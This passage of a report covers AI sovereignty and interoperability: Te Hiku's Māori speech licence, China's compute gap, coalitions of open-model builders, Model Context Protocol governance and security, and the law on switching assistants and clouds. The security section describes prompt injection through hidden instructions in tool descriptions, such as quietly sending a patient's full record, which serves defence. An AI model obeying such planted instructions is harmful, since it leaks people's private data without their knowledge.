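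Apertus takes nearly the opposite approach. Anyone may use it commercially, and the Swiss team has no say in what users build with it. Te Hiku gives up such wide use so that its community can refuse uses it doesn't want. A Māori speech system that anyone could download might help more learners, but a company could also use it to monitor Māori workers' conversations.

The licence binds only those who accept it. It can't stop a company from training on te reo from online videos, and enforcing the licence against a large foreign company would be expensive.

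Te Hiku also depends on outsiders for money and software. In 2019 the New Zealand government awarded it $13 million for a seven-year project, according to Scoop's *Te Hiku Media Launch ‘Rongo’ To Support The Correct Pronunciation*. The funding began in 2020, so it is due to end in about 2027. The speech system also uses Nvidia's software.

### Whether the local system is still needed

The evidence that Te Hiku's system is better than general ones is from 2024. *Future-proofing te reo with data science* (Cleary, 2024) cites Time magazine's judgment that it outperformed similar attempts by large technology companies. Te Hiku's chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, told Scoop (2024) that such companies still lagged in te reo pronunciation and that no proficient speakers were involved in making their tools. Jones has an interest in the comparison. General models have also improved greatly since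 then and may have caught up.

Te Hiku could find out by running current general models on its own test recordings and counting errors in northern speech separately. Suppose a general model made 80 errors in 1,000 words and Te Hiku's made 100, but 30 of the general model's errors turned northern words into nonsense. A northern school might then prefer Te Hiku's model, even if an office taking minutes would choose the general one.

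If a general model did better on every measure, accuracy would no longer justify maintaining a separate system, but control still would, because using a provider's model means sending the provider the recordings. Te Hiku might then do best to adapt an open-weight speech model on its own machines and spend its money on the specialists and the tests.

### The limits for a large state

A speech system for one language needs little computing power, but a frontier model needs so much that even China has trouble supplying it. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, has one of the country's largest AI data centres at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, November 2026), written for Epoch AI, estimates that the Horinger centre has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

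They counted the cooling units in satellite images to work out how much heat the units could remove, and therefore how much power the buildings could use, then combined this with Huawei's chip sales. They estimated computing capacity equivalent to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. By 27 November, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) put the American site at 1,475,000, which reduces Horinger's share to about 5.5%.

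The table shows how long each site would take to supply 6 million chip-hours, the amount used for Apertus. The estimates count each chip in Alps as one H100 and assume that every chip could work on the task without loss, which is never quite true.

| Site | Capacity in H100 chips | Time for Apertus's main run |
|---|---|---|
| The part of Alps used for Apertus | 4,096 | 61 days |
| All of Alps | 10,752 | 23 days |
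| Huawei Horinger | 81,000 | 3 days |
| Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | 4 hours |

China has plenty of electricity but is short of chips, because American export controls limit both what it can buy and what it can make. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia.

The 7% figure compares two sites, not two countries, and China may have larger ones. *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) describes a report that Z.ai has switched on part of a site built entirely with Chinese chips. If the report is right, the finished site could draw about six times as much power as Horinger's chips do now. Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier with far less computing power, though distilling American models may have helped. A country can therefore have good models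 without matching Colossus 2, but it would struggle to lead.

### A research commons or a coalition

Smaller countries and universities could pool their resources. Konwinski proposes a *research commons*, with governments, donors and companies paying for frontier-scale computing that researchers from many institutions could use. Konwinski compares this with the early internet, whose designers published protocols that anyone could build on. Konwinski also argues that AI would be safer if more good researchers could look for its mistakes.

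The comparison overlooks a limit on sharing chips. A million people can use a published protocol at once, but two research groups can't use the same chip at the same moment, so somebody would have to decide whose experiments run. Konwinski accepts that a commons wouldn't match the largest companies' budgets. He hopes that scarcity will push researchers towards methods the companies overlook, which may happen but can't be relied on.

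People who build open models discussed a looser arrangement at a meeting in Lausanne. EPFL's *Open-Source LLM Builders Summit* (2026) describes a coalition that participants informally called a "NATO of AI". Its members would pool computing power where that made sense and share technical standards and tests, but would keep developing their own models. Unlike Tapestry's members, they wouldn't have to train one model together.

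One objection is that separate public projects repeat one another's work and all fall behind, and the Apertus team's own results support it. Public or publicly funded projects in Switzerland, Italy, Spain and Germany have each trained a model with 7 or 8 billion weights. The four models scored between 31% and 61% on the general knowledge test, while Alibaba's similar-sized Qwen3 scored 79%. Each project had to collect text, clean it and work out for itself how to handle broken machines.

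Participants at the summit said that duplicated effort was a problem. Much of what a team learns, such as which mixture of data worked and which experiments failed, never gets into a paper. Universities reward researchers for publications and give them little credit for maintaining software that others rely on. Some participants also thought that only a small, close-knit team could make decisions fast enough to train a leading model, which would be hard for a coalition of governments to accept.

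Pooling chips would help less than it seems. Five machines the size of Alps would together have about 54,000 chips, two thirds of Horinger's capacity and less than 4% of Colossus 2's. Sharing what each team has learned is cheaper and might achieve more, since Apertus did badly despite a respectable amount of computation. If one team spends a month tracing crashes to a faulty driver and publishes the cause, four other teams can each save a month.

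The objection is therefore right about only some of the work. Five countries gain nothing by each writing software to remove duplicate web pages. But nobody else is doing the work of the Romansh speakers who correct Romansh translations, or of Te Hiku's specialists when they reject a version that misspells northern words. A coalition could share the software, the test methods and perhaps a base model, and leave each member to choose its own data and decide when its model is ready. Te Hiku could join on those terms and publish how it tests for regional speech without handing over any recordings.

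## Open standards for connecting AI systems and changing provider

A coalition can share software and tests only if its members' systems are compatible. An *open standard* is a published technical rule that anyone may implement, so that different makers' products work together. The main one for AI is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects AI applications to outside tools such as calendars, databases and hospital records. Anthropic released it in November 2024 and gave it to a foundation a year later. Many of its supporters expect it to save programmers work and hope it will also keep customers from depending on one provider.

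### How an AI application uses an outside tool

Suppose a doctor asks an AI application to draft a discharge letter, and the patient's prescriptions are in the hospital pharmacy's database. In MCP's terms, the application is the *host*, and the program that gives it access to the database is a *server*. The host has a separate component, a *client*, for its connection to each server. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* describes how they work together:

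1. The hospital connects the host to the pharmacy's server, and the host creates a client for it.
2. The client can ask the server which versions of the protocol and which features it supports.
3. The client asks what tools the server has. The server sends back each tool's name, a description in ordinary language, and the inputs it needs. One tool might list a patient's current prescriptions and need a patient number.
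4. The host shows the list to the model. When the doctor asks for the letter, the model chooses the prescription tool and fills in the patient number.
5. The client sends the request, and the server looks up the prescriptions and returns them.
6. The host adds them to the model's prompt, and the model writes the letter.

Sometimes the server needs more information, such as the doctor's confirmation before it changes a record. It then replies with a question, and the client repeats the original request with the doctor's answer attached.

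In earlier versions of the Model Context Protocol, the client and server first exchanged opening messages, and the server then had to keep track of the session. The version released on 28 July removed both requirements (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Each request now carries everything the server needs, so a large hospital can run several copies of the pharmacy server and let any of them answer.

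None of these steps depends on which company made the model. If the hospital switches to another AI application that supports MCP, it can connect the new one to the same pharmacy server.

### 60 implementations instead of 500

Without a standard, every application needs its own connector for every tool, so ten applications and 50 tools need 10 × 50 = 500 connectors. With MCP, each application implements the client side once and each tool implements the server side once, for a total of 10 + 50 = 60 implementations. Adding an eleventh application then takes one more implementation instead of 50 more connectors.

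Newcomers gain the most from open standards. A small company that makes records software for rural clinics could hardly persuade ten AI developers to each write a connector for it, but it can write one server that works with all ten. The company still has to manage logins and check that different models use its tools correctly, so writing one server instead of ten connectors doesn't cut the work to a tenth.

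MCP has spread quickly. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) counted more than 10,000 active public servers and 97 million monthly downloads of the main programming kits. By July 2026, monthly downloads were close to half a billion, according to the project's release announcement. Downloads exaggerate the growth in users, because companies' automated systems often download the same kit every time they test a program. Anthropic's rivals have adopted the protocol too, which is better evidence of its spread. They include OpenAI for ChatGPT, Google for Gemini and Microsoft for Copilot. Honeycomb, which sells software monitoring tools, says AI agents now make nearly 20% of the interactive queries it handles each month.

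### Who controls the protocol

On 9 December 2025 Anthropic donated MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the Linux Foundation, the nonprofit that supports the Linux operating system and many other open-source projects. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block co-founded the fund, with support from Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, Cloudflare and Bloomberg. Anthropic said that MCP's decision-making process would stay the same.

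The Agentic AI Foundation's board deals with strategy, policy and new projects, and companies mostly buy their seats on it. Each of the eight Platinum members pays at least $350,000 and gets a guaranteed seat. No Platinum places are left. Gold members pay at least $200,000 and can stand for a shared seat. Approved nonprofits, universities and government bodies can join free but have no vote. The foundation's *Governing Board* lists eight people, who work for Amazon, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Cloudflare, Anthropic, Bloomberg and Shopify.

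The membership is much broader than the board. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced in October that it had 305 member organisations. The newest non-voting members included Mozilla and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the American government's standards body. Cornejo (2025) quotes Melvin Carvalho's reply on a web standards mailing list that the foundation looked like "a pay for access model". That fairly describes the board, but anyone can use the protocol or propose changes to it without paying.

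A separate group of maintainers decides what goes into the protocol. The governance rules of the Model Context Protocol give the final say to two lead maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, who both work for Anthropic. They can veto any decision, and they appoint and remove the core maintainers, who vote on changes. Under the project's contributor ladder, which defines each role, lead maintainers serve for life, and there is no way for others to rise to the position.

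Only the lead maintainers can propose changes to the governance rules. Two thirds of the core maintainers must approve each change, and so must the legal entity that the Linux Foundation uses for such projects. The core group has eight members, including the two leads, so a change needs six votes and the leads must persuade at least four colleagues. At least three of the eight work for Anthropic, and the others include employees of Amazon and OpenAI. The voting rule limits the leads' power, but less than it seems to, because they can remove colleagues who disagree with them.

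### How a large company could steer it

Anthropic could use its employees' veto to block a feature that would help a competitor. To guard against this, the project requires maintainers to record their decisions and the discussions behind them where all maintainers can see them. Maintainers also hold their positions as individuals and keep them if they change jobs, a rule meant to "prevent capture by any single organization". But a maintainer whose employer pays for the work still has a reason to consider that employer's interests.

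The licence offers stronger protection, because anyone may copy the specification and develop it separately. If OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all moved to a copy, most makers of tools would probably follow, and Anthropic's veto would apply only to a protocol that few people used. A hospital has the same legal right, but no one would follow it, so the licence protects customers from these companies less well than it protects the companies from one another.

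A company can also gain influence without controlling the standard. The July release lets developers add optional *extensions*, such as showing a form or a chart inside a conversation. Suppose ten applications support basic MCP, but a hospital's scheduling tool needs an extension that only three of them support. The hospital can then choose from only three applications, even though the standard is as open as before.

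Kraishan (2026) counted 21,643 servers in MCP's public registry in August, while Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) puts the number in Claude's own directory at just over 950. Users can add other servers themselves, but many will choose from the directory, so Anthropic's choices about what to list affect which small toolmakers find customers. Anthropic has good reasons to be selective, given the security problems described below.

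Rapid changes to the standard favour companies with many engineers. Cloudflare supported the July version on the day it came out, while a two-person firm might need weeks to adapt. The project now gives at least twelve months' notice before removing a feature, which helps small firms considerably. It has also tried to rely less on its core maintainers, who in March still had to review every proposal in full. The project's 2026 roadmap called this a bottleneck. The project planned to let trusted working groups approve proposals in their own fields.

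### The security record in 2026

A standard that makes it easy to connect tools also makes it easy to connect harmful ones. A model uses each tool based on the tool's description, so an attacker can hide instructions there. For example, an attacker could add an instruction to send a patient's full record with every request, and the doctor using the system would probably never see it.

Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, checked the code of 14,353 servers from the registry with a program, which flagged 11.1% of them for a serious weakness. After checking a sample of the findings by hand, Kraishan lowered the estimate to about 7.6% because many were false alarms. The most common problem was that anyone on the network could use a server without logging in. A server's popularity among programmers was a poor guide to its safety.

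Servers also change after people have started to trust them. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 370 had moved to a different internet host while keeping the same name. Most of these moves may have been innocent, such as a change of hosting company, but a criminal who bought a popular server could also move it this way. Kraishan points out that under the protocol, people who have already installed the server get no notice of the move. The registry also doesn't record what each tool does in each version. A hospital could protect itself by recording the version and address it has approved and blocking the server if either changes.

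In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) tested live servers in July. Of 414 servers, 91.8% didn't use OAuth, a common system for granting access. A weather forecast server may not need it, but one that reads prescriptions needs some form of access control. Padilla found 68 vulnerabilities worth reporting, including ways to reach databases and private networks. Of the servers found earlier, 41.6% disappeared in one three-day period, which suggests that many were experiments.

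Large organisations made mistakes too. *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a researcher's account of a flaw shared by Google, JPMorgan, a French government agency, an Indonesian city and the database company Weaviate, all of which fixed it. Such flaws let an attacker use a server to reach addresses inside its owner's private network. Separately run servers can fail in the same way, as can AI models from different makers.

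The July version closes some of these gaps and leaves others to developers. SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026) summarises an analysis by the security company Akamai. Because servers no longer track sessions, the client may have to hold that information, and an attacker who alters it might take over a task or reach someone else's data. SC Media also reports that the new version makes OAuth compulsory, but the project's own overview only recommends it, so a hospital can't assume that a server supporting the latest version requires a login.

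### What the protocol leaves out

MCP's documentation says that the protocol "does not dictate" how applications use models or manage the information they receive. That keeps the standard simple enough for rivals to agree on, but it leaves out much of what ties a customer to a provider:

- **Weights.** MCP gives the hospital no right to the model or to any weights the provider has adapted for it.
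- **Memory.** Many assistants keep notes about their users, such as a doctor's preference for short letters. MCP has no common format for these notes.
- **Corrections.** If the doctor adds a missing drug to a letter, nothing in the protocol requires the application to store the change or let the hospital export it.

The protocol may even help the host's owner learn more than anyone else. If an assistant uses ten servers, each server receives only the requests sent to it, while the host receives the results from all ten and the doctor's reactions to them. Business contracts may forbid the provider to train on this information, as Anthropic's do, but the standard itself does not.

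The foundation's other projects fill some of the gaps. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Projects* lists Agent Skills, a format for written expertise that agents can reuse, and AGENTS.md, a format for instructions to coding agents. A company can copy files in either format to another provider. A third project, Agent2Agent, lets agents on different platforms exchange tasks. None of the three is a format for an assistant's memory.

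### Moving an assistant to another provider

Suppose a self-employed translator has used one assistant for two years and wants to move to a cheaper one. The assistant can access the translator's calendar and invoices, has taken part in 1,500 conversations, and has learned that one client hates semicolons.

| What the translator has | Does it transfer? | How |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar and invoicing tools | Mostly | Connect the same MCP servers to the new assistant and log in again |
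| Written instructions and glossaries | Yes | Copy the files, then check that the new model follows them |
| Past conversations | Partly | Export them as a file, if the provider allows it; the new assistant may be able to search them |
| The assistant's notes about the translator | Partly | Ask the old assistant to write them down, and give the result to the new one |
| Corrections | Only with work | Find them in the old conversations, unless the translator kept a separate list |
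| The model's weights | No | The translator never had them |

OpenAI lets ChatGPT users export their conversations. Anthropic provides a ready-made request for transferring memory, which people can paste into their old assistant before importing the answer into Claude. This is useful, but the transfer covers only what the old assistant includes in its answer, and a translator who switches can't easily tell what is missing. The answer might include a client's dislike of semicolons but not the reason, which was that the client's software couldn't display them.

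Corrections are harder to recover. At two minutes each, looking through the 1,500 conversations would take the translator 50 hours. The new assistant could search them in minutes, but it might mistake a joke or a one-off request for a lasting rule, so the translator would still have to check the results.

No law or widely adopted standard from 2026 appears to deal specifically with moving an assistant's memory. The closest legal right is in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018. In many cases, it lets people get the personal data they gave a company in a machine-readable form, and have it sent directly to another company where this is technically possible. European regulators interpret this to include data the company collects by observing how someone uses a service, but not the conclusions it draws from that data. The translator could therefore take a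 message that mentions an unpaid bill, but probably not the assistant's note that the translator worries about money. People can ask to see such notes under a different right, but the company doesn't have to supply them in a form that another assistant can use.

The translator could get around the problem by keeping the notes and corrections in a file and connecting it to any assistant through an MCP server. This is the personal version of Nadella's learning loop, in which a company stores its corrections outside the model. It works only if the translator makes each assistant write its notes to that file, since most will go on keeping their own. The file would also contain two years of personal details, so the translator would have to trust every assistant that could read it.

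### What happened to email and the web

According to the Agentic AI Foundation (2025), Cloudflare's technology chief, Dane Knecht, said at the foundation's launch that standards like MCP let anyone build agents "without the fear of vendor lock-in". Email is a good test of that claim, because it has used open standards for more than forty years. Anyone may run an email server and send messages to any mailbox in the world.

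A few companies nevertheless hold most personal mailboxes. Google said in January 2026 that Gmail had 3 billion users, roughly half of everyone online. Running a mail server is legal and technically possible, but it takes constant work to keep out spam and to stop other providers from treating the server's own messages as spam. Google can spread that work over billions of accounts, and it can learn from far more examples of spam than a school can.

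Google's size also lets it add rules to the open standard. Since 2024, anyone who sends more than about 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses has had to prove their identity in particular ways and keep spam complaints low. These rules reduce fraud and leave most people better off. But a hospital that sends appointment reminders has to follow them whether or not it uses Gmail, because so many of its patients do.

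The open email standard still made it much easier for new providers to compete. When Gmail opened in 2004, Hotmail and Yahoo were much larger, but Gmail could grow because its first users could write to everyone at the older services. A new messaging app without a shared standard has to persuade people's friends to move too.

Changing email provider is easier for people who own their address. A hospital with its own internet domain can switch and keep all its addresses, while someone whose address ends in gmail.com can copy the old messages but has to give everyone a new address. For an AI assistant, memory and corrections matter in much the same way as the address. MCP makes it easier to reconnect the tools, but a translator who can't take the memory to a new assistant has a strong reason to stay with the old one.

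Tom Wheeler, who headed the American communications regulator from 2013 to 2017, argues in Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) that today's largest platforms grew because open internet standards let them reach customers without anyone's permission. Once they were dominant, he says, they used their control of data and distribution to shut others out.

Wheeler expects the same companies to do this again with AI, in data, computing power and models. He cites research by MIT and Georgia Tech showing that closed models account for about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue, even though open ones are often cheaper. He blames this partly on the interfaces through which other programs use the models. When OpenAI changed the interfaces for GPT-3.5, hundreds of applications faced costly changes. He wants regulators to secure fair access to data and computing power before a few companies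 can charge everyone else for it.

His history is a persuasive warning about what open standards can't prevent. MCP covers the connection between an application and its tools, but it doesn't address any of Wheeler's three points, such as a start-up's access to chips. But the comparison is less exact than he suggests. OpenAI and Anthropic were not among the companies that dominated the web, although they rent much of their computing power from some of those companies. The usage figure may also be out of date, since Chinese models, many of them open-weight, have become so popular.

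A financial crash could make the problem worse. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that dominant firms could absorb weakened rivals, as happened with the railways, unless regulators act first. An open standard would not prevent such purchases. If Google bought five of the ten applications in the earlier example, all ten would still connect to the same 50 tools, but customers would have fewer companies to choose from.

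### The right to leave a cloud provider

Switching AI assistants is much easier than switching the cloud provider that stores a company's data and runs its software. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives cloud customers a right to leave. A contract can't require more than two months' notice, and the old provider normally has 30 days to complete the move. If that is technically impossible, the provider can take up to seven months but must explain why.

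Providers must also remove technical and contractual obstacles to switching. Sofi notes that from January 2027 they can no longer charge customers for taking their data out. They may still pass on the cost of moving data between two clouds that a customer uses at the same time. Sofi advises keeping a second provider in use, but because of this cost, doing so could remain more expensive than leaving the first.

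The end of exit fees will matter less than it sounds, because the fees can be a small part of the cost of switching. Suppose a hospital has 200 terabytes of scans and its cloud provider charges $0.08 a gigabyte to take them out. The fee is 200,000 × $0.08 = $16,000. If rebuilding the software for the new cloud costs $300,000 in engineers' time, abolishing the fee saves about 5% of the total. The duty to remove technical obstacles could save far more, but it is much harder to enforce, because a provider and a regulator can disagree about which obstacles are avoidable.

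The Data Act may also help customers of AI services that run in the cloud. It entitles them to export their inputs to a service, its outputs, and the related records, unless these contain the provider's trade secrets or intellectual property. A law firm could reasonably argue that this covers its lawyers' corrections. Weights that a provider has fine-tuned on those corrections are a harder case, because the provider could claim them as its own. Even if the firm won the right to export the adapted weights, they might be useless without the original model.

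Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), concluded after a two-year inquiry that technical barriers, exit fees and software licensing lock customers into their current cloud providers. The inquiry recommended that the CMA consider investigating whether Microsoft and Amazon have *strategic market status*, a designation that would let it set rules for each company. For now, Sofi reports, the CMA has relied on steps the companies agreed to take on exit fees and on making their services work together.

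Voluntary steps are quicker than a legal fight, and the regulator can adjust them as technology changes. But they protect customers less if a company does the minimum, whereas the EU's rules bind every provider and give customers rights. The CMA has opened a separate investigation into Microsoft's business software, which could address licences that make the software more expensive to run on Amazon's or Google's cloud. A technical standard can't solve that problem, because a hospital may be able to move every file and program to another cloud but still stay with Microsoft if the licences would cost too much elsewhere.
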